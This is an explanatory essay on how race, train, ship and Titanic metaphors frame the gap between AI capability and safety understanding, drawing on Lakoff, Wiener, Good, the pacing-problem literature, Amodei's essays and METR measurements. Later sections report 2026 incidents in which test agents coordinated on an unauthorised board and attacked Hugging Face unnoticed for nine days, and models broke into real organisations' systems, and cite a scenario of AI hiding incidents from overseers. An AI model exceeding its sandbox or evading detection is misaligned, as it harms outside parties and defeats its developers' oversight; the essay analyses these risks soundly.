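# Metaphors for the pace of AI development and catastrophic risk

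## What a metaphor does and what these metaphors are about

Researchers, company executives, politicians and critics of the industry often describe the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) development through something more familiar, such as a race, a ship or a car near a cliff. Most of them are making the same point, that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. The metaphors differ a good deal in what they suggest doing about it. If AI development is like a car near a cliff, the obvious response is to slow down, but slowing down in a race means losing.

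Here is an invented sentence of the usual sort: "AI is a train picking up speed on track that crews are still laying." It is a *metaphor*, a description of one thing in terms of another. The speaker borrows from railways, the *source*, to describe AI development, the *target*. The *mapping* is the list of which part of the source stands for which part of the target:

| Railway | AI development |
|---|---|
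| The train's speed | How quickly AI systems gain new abilities |
| The crews laying track | People working out how to predict, test and control those systems |
| The end of the finished track | The point where systems can do things that nobody knows how to control |
| A derailment | A catastrophe |
| The passengers | Everybody |

The speaker spelled out almost none of this and never mentioned a derailment. Listeners fill in the rest from what they know about trains. They also supply an *implied remedy*, the action that a metaphor makes seem obvious. Here the remedy is to slow the train or hire more crews, though nobody has yet argued for either.

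A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. Trains are made of steel and AI systems are not, but this doesn't affect the conclusion here. It does matter that a train has one driver, while several companies in more than one country build advanced AI, so it is unclear who should receive an order to slow down. A less obvious disanalogy is that track crews can work while the train is stopped, but safety researchers learn some of what they know by testing the newest systems, so a full stop would take away part of their material. How large a part is a factual question that we can't answer by thinking about railways.

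### Metaphors in thought

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people think and act through metaphors as well as speak in them, mostly without noticing. They wanted to overturn an old view of metaphor as poetic ornament. Their opening example is ARGUMENT IS WAR (they write the names of metaphors in capitals). English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims and shooting down objections. They also treat the other person as an opponent, plan a strategy, and feel that they have won or lost. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the participants are performers trying to be balanced and pleasing to watch. People from our culture would probably not recognise this as arguing.

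The evidence for this is mainly linguistic, as the book acknowledges. People clearly talk about arguments in military terms, but the claim that these terms shape how they argue is an inference from how they talk. Experiments are needed to show that changing the metaphor changes anyone's mind.

*The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) analyses the metaphor LOVE IS A JOURNEY. The lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their shared goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. Travellers in a stuck car have only a few options. They can get it moving again, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out and leave it. When one of the lovers says "we're stuck", a listener understands the corresponding options for the relationship without explanation. A metaphor therefore supplies a short list of possible actions as well as vocabulary,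 which is how it implies remedies. Anyone who accepts that AI development is a speeding car has more or less accepted that the choices are to brake, steer or crash.

Lakoff also separates the mapping from the phrases that express it. "Dead end", "crossroads" and "spinning our wheels" are three expressions of one metaphor. Similarly, people say that a field advances, a laboratory is ahead, regulators lag, or a model is at the frontier. These phrases all treat development as movement along a road, though hardly anyone hears them as figures of speech. A speaker who calls for brakes on AI is extending a mapping the audience already has, which is probably why nobody needs the remark explained.

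In the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter responded to an energy crisis by declaring "the moral equivalent of war". According to Lakoff and Johnson, the metaphor implied an enemy, a threat to national security, targets, a chain of command and calls for sacrifice. They argue that it justified policy, because anyone who accepted it already had grounds for giving energy top priority and asking the public to go without. Amory Lovins, who wrote about energy policy, described the same problem as a choice between a hard path of coal, oil and nuclear power and a soft path of sun, wind and other renewable supplies. His metaphor had no enemy and supported a different policy. Carter's metaphor prevailed, which Lakoff and Johnson attribute to his having more power than Lovins.

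Schön (1979), in *Generative metaphor*, made the related argument that in social policy, people have to decide what the problem is before solving it, and that they decide by telling stories that grow out of metaphors. Slow regulation of AI is a problem in a story about a runaway train, but the regulation itself can become the problem in a story about a race against a rival country.

Lakoff and Johnson went further, denying that there is any absolute, objective truth. They held that truth is always relative to a system of concepts that metaphor largely defines. A reader can accept that metaphors steer attention without accepting this view of truth. Whether a given AI system can break into a bank's network, for example, does not depend on what anybody compares it to.

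### Analogies and frames

An *analogy* is an explicit comparison from which someone draws a conclusion about the less familiar thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: S is similar to T in certain known respects, S has some further feature Q, and therefore T also has Q or something like it. For example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was "not unreasonable" to think that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons.

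The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied terms for checking such an argument. He called the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target the neutral analogy. Reid's problem was the neutral analogy. He could observe moons and axes, but he knew very little about the things that matter most to living creatures, such as air and surface water. Comparisons with AI can have the same problem, since the features that are easy to see (the speed, the number of competitors) need not be the ones that decide the outcome.

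The sentence about the train becomes an analogy only when the speaker adds, "and trains that run out of track derail, so this will end in disaster unless we slow down." It then has premises to examine and a conclusion to dispute. Philosophers disagree about how much support such an argument can give its conclusion.

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that makes some features and responses more prominent than others. In *Framing*, the article usually cited for the concept, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) writes that frames define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a treatment, though a given text may do only some of these. His example is American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the Cold War, which presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgment, and US support for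 the other side as the treatment.

Metaphor is one of several ways to frame an issue, and literal wording can also do it. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain programme was described by the number of people it would save, 200, 72 percent chose it. When it was described by the number who would die, 400, 22 percent did. Both descriptions were literal and gave the same outcome. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, since people bring their own ideas to what they read.

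Scholars use "frame" in several other senses. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, traces the word to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1975 work on knowledge representation, and complains that inconsistent definitions lead researchers to credit frames with effects that have other causes. He too adopts Entman's definition.

### What AI is, and the situation people are in

Most writing about AI metaphors concerns what AI *is*: a tool, a mind, an alien, a parrot. Matthijs Maas counted 55 analogies for AI, its uses and its effects in *AI is Like…*, a policy-oriented review from the Institute for Law & AI. The "stochastic parrot", from 2021, is a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding what they mean. Stock pictures of AI tend to show a glowing blue human brain. HIIG's *AI as a flying blue brain* (2022) criticises these pictures for suggesting that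 the machine works like a brain.

In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, published on Making Science Public, Brigitte Nerlich ranks metaphors by how human they make the system seem. Calculators and maps are at the bottom, assistants and tutors are fairly high, and sorcerers and golems are at the top. Oracles and crystal balls were common in her 2024 list, whereas funhouse mirrors and snake oil were more common in the academic papers she surveyed in 2025. The choice of metaphor matters in practice because it affects trust. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that calling a system a "tool" or an "oracle", for example, affects whether people rely on it too much or use it too little.

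Race, ship and car metaphors describe the situation people are in with AI: how fast things are going, towards what, and who is at the controls. They are largely independent of metaphors for what AI is. Somebody can think that a chatbot is a parrot and that the companies building it are in a reckless race, while somebody else can believe that it has a mind and see no urgency. "Doomsday machine", which is on Nerlich's list, is a borderline case. It describes both a kind of object and a predicament, because such a machine is meant to be unstoppable once it starts.

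The metaphors covered here describe the situation, and they have been studied less. In another survey, Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, Nerlich reported finding no academic analysis of the metaphors of AI safety, such as "guardrails". Stone's work helps a little. He sorted 685 metaphors from a research database, checked the result against 82 earlier studies, and arrived at 49 recurring types. His scheme treats race as a kind of JOURNEY and car as a kind of MACHINE. One database entry, which describes a nation's future as the path of a boat, could have gone under either heading, but Stone put it under JOURNEY because it stresses movement and direction. The ships, races and cars in talk about AI share that stress.

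### The claim behind most of them

Without the scenery, most of these metaphors come down to a claim in three parts.

1. *Capability*, meaning what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or observed in use, is growing fast.
2. *Safety understanding*, meaning knowledge of how to predict, test and control what AI systems do, is growing more slowly.
3. The difference between the two could end in catastrophe.

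*Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Job losses, fraud and unfair automated decisions can be very serious, but they fall outside this definition.

Each part can be false on its own. Someone might agree that AI systems are improving quickly and that nobody understands them well, but reject the third part because they think the systems are too limited, or too easy to switch off, to do damage on that scale. Someone else might reject the second part because they think safety research is keeping up. The image of a ship heading for an iceberg conveys all three parts at once, which makes it hard to notice that they need separate evidence.

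Even the bare version is partly metaphorical. "More slowly" implies that capability and safety understanding can be measured in the same unit of speed, and no such unit exists. A more literal version is that developers build systems that can do some new thing before anyone knows how to predict, test and control systems that do it. This claim doesn't strictly require acceleration, or even a widening gap. If the knowledge always comes two years late, the delay does little harm when the new ability is writing a passable school essay, but it could do a great deal when the ability is breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The worry can therefore grow while the delay stays the same, which a metaphor only about speed doesn't capture.

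### Five questions

Five questions are enough to take most metaphors of this kind apart:

1. What is moving?
2. What is the danger?
3. Who is in control?
4. What is the implied remedy?
5. What is missing?

They overlap with Entman's list of what frames do. The first is an addition to that list, because speakers who agree that something is going too fast often mean different things by "something": the technology, a company, a country, or all of humanity.

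One example is a headline from Making Science Public: "Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on a dangerous path". In this metaphor, AI itself is moving, apparently unaided. The danger is somewhere on the path or beside it, but the wording doesn't specify what it is or how close. The headline mentions no driver or walker who could control the movement. The CEO appears only as an onlooker, although his company, which trains the Claude models, builds the technology that is moving.

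Calling AI development a dangerous path implies that guardrails are the remedy. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, questioned this: "If we're on a dangerous path, will guardrails help?" A different path would seem better. Guardrails make sense only if the path is sound and the danger lies over the edge, and on that reading, he noted, the public needs companies to protect it. The metaphor can therefore support either changing the direction of AI development or making the current direction safer.

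The headline conveys only the third part of the claim, that this might end badly. It gives no sense of speed, and it doesn't include anyone to put up the guardrails or suggest that AI could stay where it is while they do.

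## Fast machines and slow institutions

Many metaphors for AI compare the speed of the technology with the speed of whoever has to control it, such as an operator, a regulator or a legislature. The comparison is older than the AI industry, and the early versions did not involve governments.

### The sorcerer's apprentice

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of how people and machines control things by responding to information. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the comforting idea that a machine can only do what somebody has put into it, so its makers can always change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by reviewing records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

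Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it only after the machine had finished. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver sees the danger and reacts.

An off switch is useful only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand because he can't sense the position of his body. The operator of a fast machine can likewise have full power to stop it without knowing that it needs stopping. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out, and he is close to drowning when the master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might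 have drowned before he found it.

Wiener added a more mundane and perhaps more realistic example. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. The bottles pile up over months, which is slow by a computer's standards, but the owner finds out even later that nobody wants them. "Too fast" therefore means faster than the relevant information reaches a particular person. Wiener himself said that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

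Because an operator may be unable to stop a machine that acts faster than he does, Wiener concluded that people had better be sure, before they start it, that they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also wrote that understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, which is close to the modern claim that safety understanding should keep pace with capability. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, however, the master already knew the spell, while AI development may have no one with equivalent knowledge.

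### The intelligence explosion

People still designed Wiener's machines. The statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen if machines took over that job too. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

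In an explosion each reaction sets off more reactions, and nobody can adjust it once it has begun, so the metaphor implies that we should keep it from starting. Good wanted to start it, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he had also written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), that an explosion of this kind might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Like Wiener, he wanted the safety measure in place before the process began.

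Good's reasoning shows that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any person, but not that an explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each later design takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never reaches two years however many generations there are, so this would be an explosion. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, by more than the designer has improved, then each generation takes longer than the one before, and progress slows down even though machines are doing all the work. Real explosions also stop when the fuel runs out, and AI development could similarly be limited by the supply of computer chips and electricity, and by experiments that take a fixed time to run.

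### The pacing problem

Lawyers made the comparison of speeds independently. They use the term *pacing problem* to mean that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The phrase appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). The book's foreword, by the philosopher Peter French, describes the problem as a footrace between "sprinting" technologies and "plodding" legal and ethical systems.

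Gary Marchant, a law professor, tried in his chapter to document both speeds. He cited series such as computing power and DNA sequencing, which had grown exponentially for years, and argued that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower in recent decades. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied its air pollution clean-up requirements to the ozone standard then in force and made no allowance for a change, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. The law failed to keep up in this case because Congress wrote a rigid rule about something it knew would change, not because Congress was slow.

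Marchant's remedies included faster rule-making, laws that expire unless a legislature renews them, compulsory reviews, and rules that state principles instead of details. All of them aim to make the law quicker or more flexible, and none slows the technology down. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland warns that if the law waits until a new technology is nearly ready for use, the technology may already be so bound up with other systems that changing it is difficult or impossible.

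The business writer Larry Downes also contrasted fast technology with slow institutions, but he mostly wanted less law. His "Law of Disruption" (1998) states that "social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially". In *Innovation and the Legal System*, Downes (2009) described innovation and law as meeting at an "accident-prone intersection" where the crashes were becoming more numerous and more deadly, an image that might suggest a need for traffic lights. According to Selby's (2010) review of *The Laws of Disruption*, however, Downes would have given individuals a few protections online and otherwise left the internet alone, with privacy as something people could buy and sell, and insurance and security software as the answer to cybercrime. The difference in speed could equally be a reason to speed the law up or to keep it out of the way.

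The complaint is old. Selby retells a case from the late nineteenth century, when the lawyer Brooks Adams told the US Supreme Court that railroads had created a new kind of competition to which old laws could not apply, and that the law would have to adapt or collapse. American law did not collapse, which is some reason to be calm about later warnings, but this doesn't show that the law adapted in time to help the people the railroads overcharged.

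The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield offers a different account, in which law can keep up with technology and is often ahead of it. In his account, lawyers and judges sometimes wait for years on purpose, because a rule written too early would be a mistake. The length of a delay alone doesn't show whether an institution is waiting deliberately or is stuck.

### Treebeard and adolescence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used a character from *The Lord of the Rings* to apply the pacing problem to AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) begins with Treebeard, a wise, ponderous talking tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him to defend his forest against an army that is cutting it down, but he needs a full day just to say hello to another tree. Amodei finds AI and political institutions "a bit like the Hobbits and Treebeard". He writes that AI models went in four years from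 barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks they could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

The mapping becomes awkward when followed through. The hobbits match AI in speed, but they also raise the alarm, which is Amodei's role in the essay. He doesn't say what the army with the axes represents. If it represents the dangers of AI, then the companies that build AI, including Anthropic, seem to belong near it. Readers who see Amodei as a hobbit will wonder how to wake the tree, while those who place him with the army are more likely to ask why the cutting has to continue.

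Amodei's proposals in the essay are mainly about waking the tree, meaning getting slow institutions to act. He would have independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). The government could then block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. By September 2026 he was also calling for the industry to pace its own progress.

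Amodei partly defends the slowness of government that he compares to Treebeard's. Governments have grave powers, he writes, and it is usually for the best that they don't use them hastily. He also thinks that binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he says that Anthropic backed transparency laws in the meantime. The novel supports a point he only touches on, that an institution can decide slowly and still act quickly. Treebeard and his fellow tree-herders take days to decide, but then they wreck the enemy's fortress very quickly. In his last reference to the story, Amodei writes that Treebeard and his forest "are waking up".

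Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei worries that slow regulation will delay beneficial drugs. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he fears that a surge of drugs discovered with AI would overwhelm it, so he wants regulators to approve drugs sooner. Technology outpaces regulation in both cases, but his recommendations differ because he expects the technology to be dangerous in one and beneficial in the other, and that expectation needs its own evidence.

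His earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), took a different image from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask an alien civilisation is how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. In this metaphor, humanity's power is growing faster than its maturity, as a teenager can be strong enough to drive a car before he has the judgment to do it safely. Both speeds belong to humanity rather than to a separate army and tree, which avoids the trouble with the hobbits. But the metaphor also spreads responsibility over everyone, although only a few companies train the most powerful models. Everybody goes through adolescence and nearly everybody survives it, usually with adults nearby who have done it before, and humanity has no such adults. The metaphor also implies that humanity can't skip or postpone this stage,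 but whether it can postpone powerful AI is in dispute.

### Capability in numbers

Amodei's title refers to exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. The best-known measurements of such growth in AI come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, here 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

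The doubling time depends on the period. METR's January figures gave 89 days since 2024, against about seven months over 2019–2025, and later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months. Suppose that a law takes two years to pass. Two years contain six periods of four months, so the horizon doubles six times, and 2⁶ = 64. With the other doubling times the result is very different:

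| Doubling time | Growth in two years | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 11-fold | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 hours |
| 89 days | nearly 300-fold | nearly 300 hours |

Neither task length nor success rate measures danger. A system that can do 64-hour tasks isn't 64 times as dangerous as one that can do one-hour tasks. Auditing a company's accounts and breaking into its network might both take a specialist 64 hours. A system that fails half the time would be too unreliable for a hospital but might be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. How much harm a system causes depends on what it can reach and how well people have defended those targets.

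Laws do not go out of date in proportion to AI progress. A law that applies only to systems above a fixed test score may soon cover far too many systems or the wrong ones. But a duty to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons makes as much sense when AI can complete 64-hour tasks as when it can complete one-hour tasks.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so the latest figure, which is near that limit, is a lower bound. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent values by up to 20 percent. The tasks are mostly in software, and success at them may not carry over to work where the goal is vague or other people are involved.

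Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, scored 167. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Since 2024 the scores have risen in close to a straight line, whereas METR's hours have curved steeply upwards. The claim that technology is exponential and institutions are not therefore depends partly on the measure used. Still, two quite different measures show rapid growth that has sped up since 2024, so the first part of the three-part claim, that capability is growing fast, is well supported.

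### Looking for the second speed

A gap needs two measurements. For safety understanding there is nothing like METR's series. Several things could stand in for one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses how well AI safety is understood. It gives its judgments in prose, without an overall score that could be compared across years. Such a comparison would also be hard to make, because the report finds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. A test that once gave a good picture of a model's behaviour can therefore stop doing so, which reduces understanding of safety even when no earlier knowledge has been forgotten.

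Spending on safety is easier to count, but it measures effort, and twice the effort may not produce twice the knowledge. It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to record the whole cost as safety spending.

Developers' admissions may be the most informative evidence, since companies gain little by exaggerating their ignorance. Amodei makes one in a footnote about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. He writes that if a developer commits to a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter will very likely take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He adds that Anthropic has seen this happen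 several times, which amounts to admitting that a leading developer has repeatedly guessed wrong about where the danger would come from. The 95 percent reads like a figure of speech.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. During those nine days, OpenAI was like Wiener's patient with ataxia, in that it could have switched the agents off at any moment but didn't know that it needed to.

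The time between an event and its discovery would be a promising measure because, like doubling times, it can be counted in days. If developers took nine days to notice such events in 2026 and two days in 2028, that would be measurable progress. However, a trend can't be drawn from one incident, so developers would need to report others. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that American state laws may be ill-equipped for events like this one and that the European duty to report them also has serious limitations. It illustrates the risk of underreporting with two more cases from 2026, involving the software repository RubyGems and an Australian government health portal.

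Nobody has measured the gap between capability and safety understanding. People infer it from examples in which a system could do something before its developer knew how to predict or control it. These examples are real, and some are alarming. They support the literal claim that understanding lags behind capability, but they can't show that the lag is growing, which is what the metaphors of diverging speeds suggest.

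### Capability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these comparisons measure the speed of the wrong thing. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising firms. Test scores track invention, but most of the effects on society come with diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

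They argue that diffusion is slowest in safety-critical work. One of their examples, recounted in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, is a sepsis-prediction program sold by the medical-records company Epic, which performed poorly. Many systems in such fields still use decades-old statistical methods. If this is right, Treebeard has more time than the hobbits think, because the harm would come only as fast as hospitals and power companies adopt AI, not as fast as laboratories develop it. The argument also counts against legislating early. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, takes them to mean that safety laws written now against the catastrophic harms of future systems would aim at the wrong targets.

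The argument is strong for anything that has to pass through an organisation. Even if a model has a time horizon of 64 hours, a hospital still has to rewrite its procedures, and someone still has to settle who is liable when the software is wrong. The argument is weaker for misuse, as the two authors accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), where they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". So although they rely on slow diffusion in their case about jobs, their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

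Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, these tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became more secure. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They conclude that governments should help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves instead of restricting which models companies may release. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. But if a dangerous capability spreads within months, hospitals have only months to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves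 say that hospitals adopt new technology slowly and that the US government is bad at organising such work.

The incidents of 2026 raise a further difficulty because they began during testing, with no attacker or customer involved. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test. Later in July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so this exposure begins before any firm decides to buy it.

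The incidents damage some parts of the "normal technology" view more than others. They were far from catastrophic, and wrong settings in a test are an ordinary engineering mistake with fairly ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and closer monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably cite them in support of the resilience they recommend. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI was the slow institution in that episode, taking nine days to learn what its own agents had done.

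## The Titanic, icebergs and other ships

The sinking of the *Titanic* is a well-known story about a fast machine and a slow institution. The liner hit an iceberg in the North Atlantic on the night of 14 April 1912, on its first voyage, and sank in under three hours. The British government had last revised its lifeboat rules in 1894. People who worry about AI often bring up the *Titanic*, but they refer to different parts of the story.

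William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI and was on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Futurism's *Safety Theater* quotes his reason for resigning: "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". He had asked himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*, which people may have called unsinkable but which had too few lifeboats. Inquirer's *Former OpenAI employee* reports that he wants OpenAI to build more "lifeboats" for its technology. OECD's *Former OpenAI Engineer Warns of Impending AI Catastrophe* (2025), an automatically generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds his forecast that a significant incident might occur within three years without proper controls on AI. The attack on Hugging Face came about a year and a half later, but it was not a disaster on the scale of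 the *Titanic*.

Colin W. P. Lewis tells the story at more length in One Percent Rule's *The Titanic Disaster and the Conundrum of AI Safety*. In his version, the crew brushed aside ice warnings, the captain was racing for newspaper headlines, and the rules had been written for smaller ships, but he mainly blames "institutional arrogance". He says he has no solutions to offer.

Between them, Saunders and Lewis make five points, which call for different remedies. If the problem was ignored warnings, companies should listen to their safety staff. If it was speed, they should slow down. A shortage of lifeboats calls for preparing for the aftermath, and outdated rules call for new ones. The remedy for overconfidence is less clear.

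### The evidence of 1912

Lord Mersey, a judge, led the official British inquiry. Its chapter on the ice warnings, *Messages Received*, lists five wireless messages from the ship's last day. Two of them never reached the officers. One, from the steamer *Mesaba* at 9.40 p.m., reported ice in the immediate vicinity, but the wireless operator was busy sending passengers' telegrams and probably put it aside. Even so, Captain Edward Smith and three of his officers knew that evening that they were entering an ice region. Smith and his second officer, Charles Lightoller, discussed how well they would see an iceberg on such a calm night. Lightoller then told the lookouts to watch for ice.

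It is therefore too strong to say that the officers ignored the warnings. They believed them, but kept their speed and relied on seeing the ice in time. This makes the comparison with AI closer. CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that AI executives openly acknowledge the technology could endanger humanity. They keep building it, and rely heavily on tests to reveal a danger before it does harm.

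The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Findings of the Court* states that the ship was going about 22 knots, which was excessive, and that nobody gave an order to slow down. But Mersey rejected the claim that Smith was chasing a record. In *Action That Should Have Been taken*, he wrote that for at least 25 years liners on this route had kept up their speed near ice on clear nights and trusted to a sharp lookout, reportedly without casualties. He thought the practice probably came from competition and the public's wish for quick passages. Because Smith had done what other skilled captains did, Mersey called his decision a grievous mistake but not negligence, and added that it would be negligence if anyone did it again. A newspaper article from the time, archived in Papers Past, called this absurd because driving a ship at 21 knots after an ice warning was plainly reckless.

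Mersey's account is more useful than Lewis's for thinking about AI because it doesn't depend on a reckless captain. A whole industry can pick up a dangerous habit and have years of experience that seems to justify it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a similar situation in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. An employee of an AI company points to a chart on which worrying incidents have become extremely rare. A colleague replies that the AI systems may just be getting better at not being caught, a possibility sailors didn't face with icebergs.

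The *Titanic*'s lifeboats could hold 1,178 of the 2,201 people aboard, which was more than the law required. According to the inquiry's *Board of Trade's Administration*, a table of 1894 set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage and stopped at "10,000 and upwards", because the largest emigrant steamer then afloat was 12,952 tons. Ships in that top category needed 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. Emigrant ships needed three-quarters more capacity, or 9,625 cubic feet, which is room for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each. Lewis gives the requirement as 1,176 people, close to the capacity of the boats the ship carried. The *Titanic*, at 46,328 tons, could lawfully carry 3,547 people.

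Sir Alfred Chalmers, who had advised the Board of Trade on shipping for most of this period, explained why he had not changed the table. He said that Atlantic liners had an excellent safety record, that newer ships were stronger and had wireless, and that more boats would need extra crew who had nothing else to do. He also thought the state should hold back while shipowners were voluntarily exceeding the rules. People make much the same argument today about the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Mersey saw "much force" in Chalmers's explanation but ruled that it did not justify the delay.

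A quicker regulator would still not have provided lifeboat places for everyone on the Titanic. Advisers had recommended more boats in July 1911, and an MP complained in Hansard (1912) that the Board had done nothing about it since. But the longer table that the inquiry printed as *Proposed Extension of Boat Scale* would have required only 26 boats on a ship of this size. By the same arithmetic, those boats would have held about 1,380 people, some 800 fewer than were aboard. The table based the number of boats on tonnage when it should have used the number of people, and extending it would not have corrected that.

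More boats might not have been enough either. Only 712 people survived, although the lifeboats had places for many more. The crew had held no boat drill, and at least eight boats left with room to spare, partly because many passengers did not realise the danger. An official committee had also warned in 1886 that lifeboats in mid-ocean were of little use unless another ship was near. The *Carpathia* picked up the survivors. The AI equivalent of lifeboats would be the kind of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack. Such measures make sense for disasters that leave somebody able to help, which human extinction would not.

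Before the disaster there was plenty of confidence in the safety of ships, though the inquiry's formal answers do not use the word "unsinkable". The Board's principal ship surveyor had wanted to relax the boat rules for ships with good watertight compartments, and changed his mind only after the Titanic sank. There was evidence for this confidence. According to Tim Maltin's *Regulations stated that there should be enough lifeboats for everyone on board* (2019), ships or lives were lost on only 25 of the 32,000 Atlantic voyages in the previous 20 years, with 148 deaths in all.

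### How fast is too fast?

"Excessive speed" has a fairly exact meaning here. Suppose that a ship is moving at speed *v* and the officer needs time *t* to react. The ship covers a distance *v·t* before anything happens. If it then slows down at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v/a* to stop, at an average speed of *v/2*, and so travels another *v²/2a*. The ship is safe only if it can see the hazard from further away than the two distances together:

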